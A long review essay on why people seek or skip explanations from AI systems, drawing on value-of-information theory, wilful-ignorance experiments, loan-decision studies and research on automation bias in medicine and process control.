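More recent work from Jessica Hullman's group at Northwestern University starts instead with the most that an explanation could improve a decision. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, compare people with an ideal agent who knows how often each combination of evidence goes with each outcome and always takes the best action. They prove that if this agent already has the facts of the case and the AI's output, an explanation computed from those two things adds nothing, because it can only rearrange or summarise what they contain.

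The explanation was valuable to the loan officer because she hadn't seen the credit file and it told her something about what was in it, so her case isn't a counterexample. If she had read the file and reasoned perfectly, pressing "why?" would have been a waste of time. Real people overlook entries and misjudge what they imply, so an explanation can still help them. But someone who offers an explanation alongside the full record is assuming that readers haven't learned everything they could from the record.

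The paper distinguishes three quantities. The first is how much an ideal agent could improve its decisions by using all the evidence in the case instead of treating every case alike. The second is the part of that improvement that people don't already achieve in their own decisions. The third is how much people's decisions change when they receive the explanation, which only an experiment can measure.

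The first quantity was calculated for a simplified medical decision, using hospital records and chest X-rays. A biopsy scored 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 if not, and leaving the patient alone scored 0.5. Using the evidence well could raise the average score by about 0.12, or roughly 25%, over the best fixed policy. No explanation in that task could add more than this, and a designer can calculate the limit before building any explanations. If the limit is close to zero, explanations can barely improve decisions, so there is no point in asking why users don't open them.

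When a user decides whether to press the button, she has only her own guess about how much the explanation will help, not any of these quantities. She may base that guess on the last few explanations she read. People could therefore ignore an explanation that an experiment would show to be useful.

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied the second quantity, the information missing from people's own decisions. They asked 421 people in the United States to estimate the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Participants saw six facts about each house, but the researchers disguised two of them (the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials) as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with altered numbers. One AI used all six facts, and the other used only the four that people could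 understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that the two were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%.

The AI that knew something people didn't was slightly more helpful. It reduced their average error by 6.24 percentage points, against 5.96 for the other, and the uncertainty intervals for these figures overlap. The type of explanation made a bigger difference. For users of the six-fact AI, the reductions were:

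| Explanation | Reduction in error (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.96 |
| Ordinary feature importance | 5.88 |
| Feature importance, with highlighting where the AI had information people lacked | 6.94 |

Ordinary feature importance did no better than no explanation. Some of the facts that influenced the AI's estimate had already influenced the person's. The highlighting instead marked the facts most likely to add to what people already knew, which the researchers had identified from earlier human guesses. With the four-fact AI, which had less to add, the highlighted version reduced errors by only 5.31 points, below that AI's average across all the formats. So how much highlighting helps depends on its content.

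The researchers designed the task to create the gap in people's knowledge, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept. As in the maze studies, participants did not have to open any explanations. The result is about what an explanation should contain to be worth opening.

The same paper reanalyses an earlier study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions alone could deliver about 65% of the improvement that an ideal agent could get from all the available information. People's judgments captured about 15% unaided and about 30% after they saw the AI's predictions. People thus had most of the useful information in front of them but didn't use much of it. For example, they underused flickering faces as a clue more than the AI did. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), an earlier paper in this line of work, suggests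 using explanations to point people to such clues. *ComplLLM* (2026) applies the idea to written records by training language models to pick out relevant information that existing decisions don't reflect.

If most explanations repeat what users already know, skipping them is often reasonable. A user who has opened ten and learned nothing new has evidence that the eleventh won't add anything either. But she will probably also skip the one that mentions something she missed.

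### Wanting information for other reasons

The theories discussed so far value information by its effect on decisions, but people also want to know many things they can't use. *The demand for and avoidance of information* describes curiosity as a desire to fill gaps in one's knowledge, and cites studies in which people made real sacrifices to satisfy it. People also turn down free information.

Sharot and Sunstein (2020), in *How people decide what they want to know*, proposed that people estimate three effects of information before deciding whether to seek it. Instrumental utility is the expected effect on how well they act, which is close to Howard's value of information. Hedonic utility is the expected effect on how they feel, and cognitive utility is the expected effect on how well they understand. Each can be positive, zero or negative. In their theory, people combine the three into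 an overall value and seek the information if the total is positive. These estimates can be wrong, and according to *Would You Want to Know?*, a summary of the theory, people sometimes seek too much or too little information.

The emergency doctor might see the score of 8 after she has already told a family that their father can go home. On a scale from −3 to +3, she expects the explanation to be useful (+2) and fairly interesting (+1), but also to make her feel bad (−2), because it may show that she has made an embarrassing mistake. If she gives usefulness 60% of the weight and interest and feelings 20% each, the total is 1.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 1.0, and she opens the explanation. A colleague with the same expectations who gives feelings 60% and usefulness and interest 20% each gets 0.4 + 0.2 − 1.2 = −0.6, and leaves it closed despite expecting it to be useful.

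Kelly and Sharot (2021), in *Individual differences in information-seeking*, tested the theory in five studies with 543 people, covering information about personal traits, finance and health. In the first, participants imagined that their family and friends had rated them on 40 traits, such as "intelligent" and "unreliable". For each trait, they said how much they wanted to know the rating. They then said how useful it would be, how they would feel if they knew it or never knew it, and how often they thought about the trait, which was the measure of cognitive utility. Usefulness, expected feelings and frequency of thought all predicted how much participants wanted to know. The model that combined all three fitted better than thirteen others, including ones that used only some of them, even after a penalty for complexity.

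People differed in what mattered most to them. Of the 80 participants in the analysis, 27.5% gave the most weight to feelings, 26.25% to how often they thought about the topic, and 20% to usefulness. The remaining 26.25% had no clearly dominant motive. Some of this variation must be noise, since the researchers estimated each person's weights from only 40 answers. But people's weights were fairly stable over time in follow-up studies, so noise can't explain all of the variation.

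It is doubtful whether these proportions apply to AI explanations. What your friends think of you is very personal, and few loan officers will feel as strongly about why a stranger received a poor rating, though a rejected applicant might. The choices were also hypothetical, and participants gave up nothing by making them. Thinking about a topic often is not quite the same as expecting to understand it better, so the study is weaker evidence for cognitive utility as the theory defines it. Still, the study makes it plausible that two people can see the same button, agree on how useful the explanation would be, and make different choices.

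### Biases in judging what an explanation is worth

In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) apply the three utilities to AI explanations. They argue that designers have treated information as valuable in itself, whereas users decide whether to engage with it based on what they expect to gain from it. Those expectations can be wrong in predictable ways, and the paper links two biases to each utility.

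| Utility | Bias | Likely effect on the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instrumental | Illusion of control: overestimating one's power to change an outcome | Asks for explanations that can't help |
| Instrumental | Automation bias: relying on an automated output instead of seeking and weighing other information | Sees no need to read |
| Hedonic | Unrealistic optimism: overestimating the chance that things will go well | Takes little interest in risks |
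| Hedonic | Impact bias: overestimating how strongly and how long news will affect one's feelings | Avoids explanations of failures and uncertainty |
| Cognitive | Illusion of knowledge: underestimating how much new information would change one's understanding | Dismisses the explanation as redundant |
| Cognitive | Confirmation bias: preferring information that supports what one already believes | Reads the supporting reasons and skips the caveats |

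The illusion of control is the one that clearly leads people to read too much. The paper's example is someone who keeps asking a forecasting system why it predicts a bad result, believing that understanding the prediction will help them prevent that result, when it depends on things outside their control. In Howard's terms, the explanation is worth nothing because no action is available, but the person still reads it and feels more capable afterwards.

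The illusion of knowledge is close to what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. People tend to think they understand how everyday objects such as zips and toilets work until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Beretta and Rinzivillo describe a user who has worked with an AI assistant for weeks, feels that they know how it thinks, and no longer opens its explanations. When it does something unexpected, they can't work out why. This would be a serious problem for on-demand explanations, because users would not notice the gap in their knowledge that would otherwise lead them to request one. It might also explain why experience with a system does not always lead to better use of it. But experienced users may also skip explanations because they have learned what these usually contain, and their behaviour would look the same.

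Reading explanations can also strengthen the illusion of understanding. Beretta and Rinzivillo note that explanations increase people's sense of understanding. A plausible list of factors may leave a doctor feeling that she knows how the score works when she knows only which inputs mattered for one patient. She would then be less likely to open the next explanation.

The paper focuses particularly on AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. An agent that explains every step may overwhelm its user with information that doesn't help them finish the task. Beretta and Rinzivillo ask when explanations should appear. Explanations given before the agent acts help with planning but add to the user's load. Those given during the task allow the user to intervene but cause interruptions, and those given afterwards help to establish responsibility but come too late to prevent harm. The value of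 information gives part of the answer, because an explanation can't improve a decision once the agent has sent the email or deleted the file. It can still help the user repair the damage or decide what to let the agent do next time.

### Could the theory fit any result?

*Not All Explanations Are Sought* is a position paper and has no data. Its examples are easy to recognise, partly because the biases it describes predict different behaviour. When a user already agrees with the AI, confirmation bias would probably lead them to read the supporting reasons with interest, while automation bias and the illusion of knowledge would probably lead them to skip those reasons. Spillner and colleagues' participants spent about half as long on their decisions when the AI agreed with them, which seems to support the second prediction over the first. But if they had spent twice as long, the same set of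 biases could have explained that just as easily.

The same problem arises with the utilities. If a researcher decides afterwards that everyone who opened an explanation expected some benefit and that everyone else expected none, no result could contradict the theory. To avoid this, researchers have to measure the expected benefits separately from the choice. Kelly and Sharot did so, and one of their simpler models could have performed best. But their participants gave the ratings after saying what they wanted to know, so some may have adjusted the ratings to match. A stricter test would collect ratings of AI explanations first, estimate each person's weights from one set of choices, and then predict a new set.

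Several of the individual predictions could be tested in the same way. To test the role of the illusion of explanatory depth, researchers could ask half the users to write down how the system reaches its outputs and the other half to write about something unrelated, then offer everyone the same button for opening an explanation. If the illusion keeps people from reading explanations, the first group should open more of them. If they don't, the illusion is probably not the main reason.

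Emotional avoidance is harder to isolate, because a button labelled "limitations" may put people off by sounding either worrying or useless. An experiment could separate these reasons by giving everyone the same financial plan to check, with the same reward for finding errors, and telling half of them that it is based on their own savings and the other half that it is based on a stranger's. If fear of bad news matters, the first group should open the section on limitations less often.

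To test whether an illusion of control leads users to request explanations, researchers could truthfully tell them that they can't affect the outcome. Any further requests would have no instrumental value, but they could come from either curiosity or the illusion, so the researchers would also need to ask users how much influence they think they have. If the illusion contributes to the requests, users who still believe they can change the outcome should make more of them.

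The theory should also account for effort. The three utilities describe benefits, and Beretta and Rinzivillo include effort mainly as the frustration and distraction of having too much to read. Yet people in Mao's experiment requested more of the same explanations when links made them easier to reach, and in the maze studies the format of a route affected how much people would pay for it. If the time needed to open and read an explanation predicted people's choices as well as the three utilities together, there would be little reason to prefer the more elaborate theory.

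Howard's narrower theory is easier to contradict, because an experimenter can calculate the value of an explanation before anyone makes a choice. In the loan example, the explanation is worth 0 to an officer with no private information and 15 to one who knows about the training. If both kinds of officer opened it equally often, they could not be responding to its value for the decision.

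## Why do people turn down explanations that would help them?

Even a free explanation can reveal something a person would rather not know. Suppose a loan officer earns a bonus when borrowers repay, and suspects that the AI marks applicants down for their race. If she opens the explanation and finds that it does, she must either overrule a rating that protects her bonus or follow it knowing that it penalizes race. She can avoid that choice by leaving the explanation closed and taking the rating at face value.

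Leaving an explanation closed to avoid learning how one's choices affect others would be wilful ignorance. People do this because the knowledge would oblige them to act less selfishly. Wilful ignorance is a form of information avoidance, which means declining free or cheap information that is relevant to one's decision.

### The moral wiggle room experiments

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) studied wilful ignorance with a game that involved no AI. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) gives the payments and results. In the basic version, one person chose between option A, which paid them $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. Although B cost the chooser a dollar, 74% of people picked it.

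In a second version, choosers could see their own payments but not the stranger's. They knew that the two sets of payments below were equally likely, and they could click a button to find out for free which one applied.

| | Option A | Option B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interests conflict | Chooser $6, stranger $1 | Chooser $5, stranger $5 |
| Interests agree | Chooser $6, stranger $5 | Chooser $5, stranger $1 |

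This time 44% of choosers never clicked, and 86% of those took A. Only 25% of people who clicked and found a conflict took A.

Anyone who would give up $1 so that a stranger gets $4 more should click. She can then choose B if there is a conflict and A if there isn't, which guarantees the stranger $5. Compared with always choosing A, this costs her 50 cents on average and raises the stranger's average payment from $3 to $5. In the basic version, 74% of people accepted the same rate of one dollar for four.

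Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people had behaved fairly in the basic version mainly because they disliked appearing unfair to themselves or others. Spiekermann mentions the more charitable possibility that some people sincerely believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. But this doesn't explain why they chose not to find out. He argues that people are obliged to look for facts that are easy to get and likely to lead to a better outcome.

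Other researchers have replicated the result many times. A comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed it in a double-blind experiment, which makes it less likely that people were trying to impress the experimenters. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants, found that 40% avoided information they could easily have had. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when everyone received it.

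However, the rate ranges from 16% to 73% across 14 studies, according to *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), which also cites studies that found no effect, including some with Norwegian participants. The default matters too. In one experiment the paper describes, far fewer people remained ignorant when they had to state whether they wanted the information, and fewer still when they would see it unless they declined. A "why?" button works like the arrangement that left the most people ignorant, because the explanation stays closed if the user does nothing. But inertia can't fully explain why people remain ignorant, since they readily clicked when ignorance no longer gave them an excuse for a selfish choice.

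### How much of the ignorance is wilful?

The 86% who took A without looking did not necessarily have selfish motives. The stranger gets $3 on average from either option, and A pays the chooser a dollar more, so a chooser who hasn't looked has no reason to take B. Someone who missed the button or couldn't be bothered to click it would also take A.

tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tried to separate these motives. They had 878 online participants make a series of choices over ten days. Some choices set the participant's own payment against a donation to charity. Others divided money between two charities, so the participant had nothing to gain.

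| What the participant was choosing between | Plausible motives for not looking | Did not look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More money for themselves or more for a charity | An excuse for selfishness, dislike of hard choices, inattention | 22.5% |
| A fair split between two charities or a larger total | Dislike of hard choices, inattention | 20.4% |
| Two donations, one simply larger than the other | Inattention | 13.5% |

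People were almost as likely to avoid the information when their own money was not involved. Each participant faced all three situations, so Pesch and colleagues could also compare each person's choices across them. Two-thirds of participants always looked. Of the refusals to look when participants' own money was at stake, about 21% fitted the pattern of someone seeking an excuse to be selfish, 33% looked like inattention, and 19% looked like a dislike of hard choices.

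These proportions are rough because the researchers inferred motives from patterns of choice rather than measuring them directly, and because the participants who dropped out tended to be less generous and less conscientious. But the study is still a good reason not to assume that people who leave an explanation closed are avoiding a moral problem. To show that they are, a researcher needs a comparison with an explanation that takes just as much effort to read but raises no moral problem.

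### When the explanation might reveal discrimination

Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, set up such a comparison in *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026). Online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender making real $10,000 loans. They read profiles of two borrowers, one of whom the AI rated as high-risk.

Descriptions of the task differ. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, participants allocated one interest-free loan between two unemployed borrowers. In *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), the plan Chan registered before collecting data, participants decided whether to approve both of two loans or only one. The difference affects what it means to overrule the AI, because a participant with two loans can treat the borrowers equally by approving both, while with one loan, helping the high-risk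 borrower leaves less for the other.

According to Altiorem's research summary, *Preference for explainable AI*, some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received $1 if the loan was repaid. Participants could choose separately whether to see the AI's prediction and its explanation. About 80% asked for the prediction, but only about 45% asked for the explanation.

Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to ask for the prediction, which could help them earn it, but they were more likely to avoid the explanation. Altiorem's summary reports a difference in avoidance of 8.8 percentage points. The AI Institute reports a difference of about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to checking the AI for fairness.

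Under the registered plan, some participants would get a hint that the AI might use demographic information, and others a hint that it might use financial factors. In another version of the choice, the profiles replaced race and gender with whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even. Reading about a phone number takes about as much effort as reading about race, but it is unlikely to make anyone feel guilty. If the bonus simply made people too focused on the money to bother with explanations, it should have had the same effect in this version, but according to the AI Institute, the gap between the two pay groups almost vanished.

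In a November 2025 abstract, reproduced in the blog post *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026), Chan wrote that the effect "disappeared" when the explanation was framed as purely financial or the demographics were hidden. Chan changed this to "faded" in the 2026 version. Moral discomfort could account for the whole effect if it disappeared, but if it only faded, something else may also have contributed. For example, people paid for repayment may have felt that the prediction already gave them the information they needed.

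Participants who opened the explanation risked being persuaded to give up a bonus. When it showed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, they were 7.4 percentage points (40.6%) more likely to move towards treating the borrowers equally, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%. The result was the same after Chan accounted for how accurate participants thought the AI would be, so doubts about its prediction don't seem to explain why they overruled it.

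Most people apparently followed the AI even after seeing a biased explanation. Some may have thought that a lender is entitled to use anything that predicts repayment. People can also talk themselves into such a principle because it suits them, as in an older experiment by Konow that Spiekermann describes. Pairs of people stuffed the same number of envelopes at different, arbitrary rates of pay, and the better-paid person then divided their joint earnings. When those who had done the dividing later split money between two strangers in the same position, they tended to favour the better-paid stranger, although they had nothing to gain. People who had not first divided their own earnings split the strangers' money equally. A loan officer could likewise read that race had lowered a rating and persuade herself that this was acceptable.

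Chan also let participants pay a small amount to reduce the bonuses of others who had accepted biased recommendations. People with repayment-linked pay lost 13.3% of their earnings on average. Altiorem reports that penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender mattered. The registered plan compares this group with people who knew and with people who had no chance to find out, but Altiorem does not specify which comparison the 51% refers to. Choosing not to know was a poor defence here, but Grossman and Hua cite an earlier experiment in which ignorance did protect people from blame, so observers may judge ignorance differently in different settings.

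The gap between the pay groups may have another explanation. People on fixed pay may have been free to be curious about whether an AI uses race, while those paid for repayment may have been concentrating on repayment. Neither group would have much interest in whether a phone number is odd or even, so the gap would shrink when the explanation covered that instead of race, even if no one was avoiding guilt. Paying people a few cents to open the explanation could test this. People who are merely uninterested should accept, whereas those who fear what it contains may still refuse. The evidence supports little more than the statement in Chan's abstract that the pattern is "consistent with willful ignorance".

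The effect is also small compared with the total number of refusals. Roughly 55% of participants declined the explanation, but repayment-linked pay made a difference of only 9 or 10 percentage points. Most of those who declined must have had other reasons, and inattention is an obvious candidate.

Concern about fairness could instead lead some people to seek out explanations. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that people discounted predictions when the explanation gave a lot of weight to gender. The study shows that some people act on signs of bias once they see them, but not that they would look for such signs.

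The way an interface introduces an explanation may also matter. Linh Vu, the first author of the meta-analysis, has suggested that strongly moral language encourages wilful ignorance by threatening people's self-image, though she says this idea needs more testing. If she is right, a button labelled "check for discrimination" could put off the people who most need to press it, although a vaguer label would give conscientious users less reason to press it.

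### Failing to see what an explanation adds

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict between fairness and money. Under his registered plan, *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), 1,000 participants would predict whether a past loan applicant had repaid, and accurate predictions would improve their chance of a bonus. The AI had labelled the applicant high-risk, and participants could bid for a one-line explanation of the main reason.

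After their first bid, participants received a free note about the applicant's two-year employment gap. The applicant had spent it on an accredited training programme and had not been dismissed from a job. Participants then bid again.

The note should have made the explanation more valuable. The AI had learned from data in which gaps usually meant that someone had lost a job, so the label might be based on a false assumption about this applicant. Participants could find out only by seeing the explanation:

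| Main reason given in the explanation | Sensible prediction without the note | Sensible prediction with the note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The employment gap | Default | Repayment |
| Something else | Default | Default |

People had little reason besides curiosity to buy the explanation unless they had the note, which meant the explanation could change the prediction, as in the earlier loan example.

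But participants' bids fell by 25.6% after they read the note. Bids rose only when participants also received a short guide that took them through the two possible cases, and the increase was then 23.7%. If both percentages are relative to the first bid, a 40-cent bid would fall to about 30 cents without the guide and rise to about 49 cents with it.

The guide's effect suggests that people turned down the explanation because of a failure of reasoning. The guide only helped them work out how they would use the explanation. It contained no new facts about the applicant and did not make the explanation cheaper or less unpleasant to read. Someone trying to avoid the explanation would have no reason to pay more for it after learning that it might change their mind. Participants also had little to feel guilty about, since a more accurate prediction helped them and harmed nobody.

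Economists call the missing step contingent reasoning, which means working out what you would do in each possible case before you know which case you are in. Participants may have thought they needed the explanation less because they had already learned about the gap from the note. The emergency doctor, who knows about her patient's walk from the car park, could make the same mistake. She may feel she can ignore the explanation because she has information the software lacks. But the walk is a reason to discount the score only if the breathing rate helped to raise it, and she needs the explanation to find that out.

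The 25.6% fall may overstate the mistake. Everyone bid first without the note and then with it, so some people may have lost interest by the second bid. Chan's design offers a way to check this, because half the participants would see any explanation they bought only after making their final prediction. They might bid out of curiosity, but the explanation would come too late to help them predict, so a similar fall in that group would point to boredom. The order of the bids can't explain why the guide made such a difference, though, since people with and without the guide bid in the same order.

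The guide's long account of why the explanation could be useful may also have led people to think the researcher wanted higher bids. The bidding method is itself hard to understand, because people have to consider what they would pay at different possible prices. A stronger experiment would teach contingent reasoning with an unrelated example, such as a medical test, and then measure whether people applied it to the loan.

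Even people who open an explanation may fail to combine it with what they know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) describes a study in which 752 people made decisions while holding private information relevant to whether they should follow the AI. Seeing the AI's reasoning, brief or extensive, made them trust its recommendations more and agree with them more. As the title indicates, it also made them use less of the knowledge that only they had. So a user can undervalue an explanation because she has private information, then neglect that information after reading the explanation.

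### Would real loan officers behave the same way?

Chan's two experiments appear in a working paper, and the main one used a single lender. The participants were online workers, not trained loan officers, and their bonus was at most a dollar. The loans were real, but a decision took effect only if a random draw selected it. With 2,500 participants planned for the main experiment, each had little chance of affecting a borrower, which may have made the explanation and the decision seem less important.

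Professionals could avoid explanations more or less than these participants did. A loan officer who earns large commissions has more to lose if an explanation leads her to overrule the AI. She also sees many applicants. If one explanation shows her that the AI penalises women, she can't easily forget it when the next woman applies, so opening it could cost her many commissions.

On the other hand, she may have to justify her decisions to a manager or an auditor, and it would then be awkward not to have opened the explanation. Keeping records of who opened explanations could either encourage her to look or discourage her. The records would show if she hadn't looked, but if she had looked and still followed a biased rating, they would be evidence that she knew about the bias.

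## How does automation bias affect checking?

A user may never weigh an explanation because the AI's output already seems to settle the question. Psychologists call this automation bias. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described it in the 1990s. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) quotes a definition from Mosier's group, which says that people use automated cues as a mental shortcut, or "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

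By this definition, automation bias is a failure to seek information. If the emergency doctor sees the score of 8 and admits her patient without looking at his chart, she has used the score in place of a search for information, whether or not the score is right. Researchers mostly detect the bias when the output is wrong, because the bias causes an error they can count only in those cases.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. One is the commission error, which means following wrong advice. For example, a doctor might follow a tool's advice to admit a patient who could safely have gone home, because a breathing rate taken after a walk had inflated his score. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a real example from software that reads heart tracings. Clinicians accepted its false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat,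 in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the hospital's software also sends an alert when a patient on the ward gets worse. If a blood result never reaches the software, no alert appears, and the doctor may not check on the patient. A "why?" button can't help her because there is no alert to explain. On-demand explanations therefore mainly guard against commission errors.

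People may also look less when they make omission errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology trade press article, reports that radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when an AI missed cancers on breast X-rays. The radiologists also looked at these cases less often and for less time, which suggests that the missing marks affected their search as well as their final judgment.

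### How a run of correct outputs could reduce checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, connected automation bias with an older idea, complacency, which means monitoring an automated process too little. They argued that attention plays a central part in both. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete for attention with the automated one. A complacent operator may simply be attending to whatever seems to need her most, even if she doesn't believe the machine is perfect. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

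Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how the problem could grow over time. Each correct output increases the user's trust, so she puts less effort into checking. If the system is reliable, nothing bad usually follows, so saving the effort looks like a good decision and she checks even less next time. A failure has the opposite effect, which the researchers expected to be much stronger because earlier studies had found that even one failure can greatly reduce trust.

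Users can come to trust a system on poor evidence. A user who skips a check may never learn that the output was wrong, and may count the error as a success. Even a real run of successes is weaker evidence than it seems. A system that is wrong 5% of the time has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of giving 20 correct outputs in a row. The next output is as likely to be wrong as the first was, though the user may feel safe by then.

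### What operators look at before they accept a diagnosis

Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested these ideas with a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, software raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and suggested what to do. The operator could verify the diagnosis by looking at tank levels, gas flows and graphs. Each reading stayed hidden until the operator clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds, so the researchers could calculate what share of the relevant readings an operator had looked at before accepting a diagnosis.

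In an experiment published in 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave some participants wrong software diagnoses during training and told others only that failures might occur. Those who had experienced failures later checked the software's diagnoses more thoroughly. Experience did not remove the problem, though. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants in that experiment followed a wrong diagnosis.

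In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used a different failure in training. The software missed two of ten faults, so no alarm sounded for those two. A comparison group again received only a warning. The analysis covered 23 engineering students. In the test that followed, the software handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of those who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. But when the software later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of participants accepted it, at about the same rate in both groups.

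The group's findings on training fit together as follows:

| What went wrong in training | Looking at readings when there was no alarm | Checking a diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong diagnoses | No increase | More thorough |
| Missed faults | 19 readings a minute, against 14 with only a warning | No change, at about 60% of the relevant readings |

People seem to have learned to distrust one function of the software while still trusting the other. A doctor who once caught an inflated score might therefore read explanations of high scores more carefully but still not check on patients who have triggered no alert. People also learned this distrust easily. After missing one fault in the test, the group that had only received a warning did almost as well as the other group, and 22% of them missed the next fault. These percentages are rough because each group had only about a dozen people.

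How much people checked on earlier faults was a good predictor of whether they would catch the wrong diagnosis. Those who caught it had looked at 89% of the relevant readings for those faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. But a fifth of those who accepted it had first looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong.

This happened more often in the 2012 study. Its first experiment had 56 engineering students, about three-quarters of whom had help from software. After a long run of correct diagnoses, the software gave a wrong one, and 18 people followed it. Eleven of them had opened all the necessary readings. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 93% of the people without software diagnosed it correctly. The software users who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it did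 not.

Manzey and colleagues suggested that some people had kept clicking, as they had been trained to, but had stopped taking in what they saw. They tested this in a second experiment with 88 students, which pointed to three ways of accepting a wrong diagnosis. One is checking too little, which is the only one a log of clicks would show. The others are seeing the contradictory evidence but discounting it, and looking at the evidence without registering it.

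The evidence for the loop itself is weaker. In the study of missed alarms, people did not check diagnoses any less over the nine faults that the software handled correctly. In the 2012 study, people gradually stopped looking at readings that were useful but not essential, but still opened more than 90% of the essential ones. They skipped essential steps mainly for the most complicated faults, where a full check meant intervening in the system as well as reading it, and mostly when their software would also carry out the repair. However, these experiments lasted only a few hours, and a doctor may use the same score for years.

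### What happens when the advice is wrong

The best-known medical experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), predates current AI systems. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

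Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so these large differences combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have been right 40% of the time, the gain was about 40 points and the loss about 20. The radiologists also had the image in front of them throughout, so their grades can't show whether they examined it less closely.

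In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, both with and without an AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without the AI but only 23.3% of the time with it. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings.

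Experience thus seems to have protected people fully in one study and only partly in the other. The form of the advice may be one reason. An expert can examine the spot marked on a scan and reject the finding, but a suggested grade with no reason attached gives her nothing specific to examine.

For language models, the closest evidence is a randomised trial of physicians trained in AI literacy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that erroneous advice from a model still misled them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites the trial as evidence of significant automation bias in diagnosis. The physicians presumably knew that language models make mistakes, but people can know that a system is fallible without knowing which outputs to check. The operators in Berlin had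 also heard that their software could fail, and most of those who had only heard it still missed the first silent fault.

Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. The review also covers a trial in which physicians may have relied too little on GPT-4, a model from 2023. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

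People may also correct for a bad system without being able to say what is wrong with it. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach asked 260 online participants to choose job applicants with the help of an algorithm's scores, which were biased for some participants. About 60% of those given biased scores did not report the bias even when the researchers asked about it directly. As a group, though, they changed more scores than people given unbiased ones. Some may have noticed that a well-qualified applicant's score looked too low and raised it, without seeing the pattern across applicants.

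### Do explanations reduce the bias or feed it?

An explanation can weaken automation bias by making an error easy to see, as the highlighted routes did in the hard mazes described earlier. It can also strengthen the bias. Users may be convinced by a plausible argument for a wrong answer, or may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, even if they don't read it.

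Bansal and colleagues reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In the drop-out study by Spillner and colleagues, people new to AI likewise switched to wrong answers almost as often as to right ones when the advice came with a text. Neither result proves that anyone skipped the explanation, because someone who read every word but lacked the knowledge to spot a bad argument would behave the same way.

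An experiment could separate these possibilities by promising some participants an explanation that they can open only after giving their final answer. Any increase in how often they follow wrong advice would have to come from knowing that an explanation exists, because they could not have read it. If there were no increase, the content of explanations would be the more likely cause of the earlier results.

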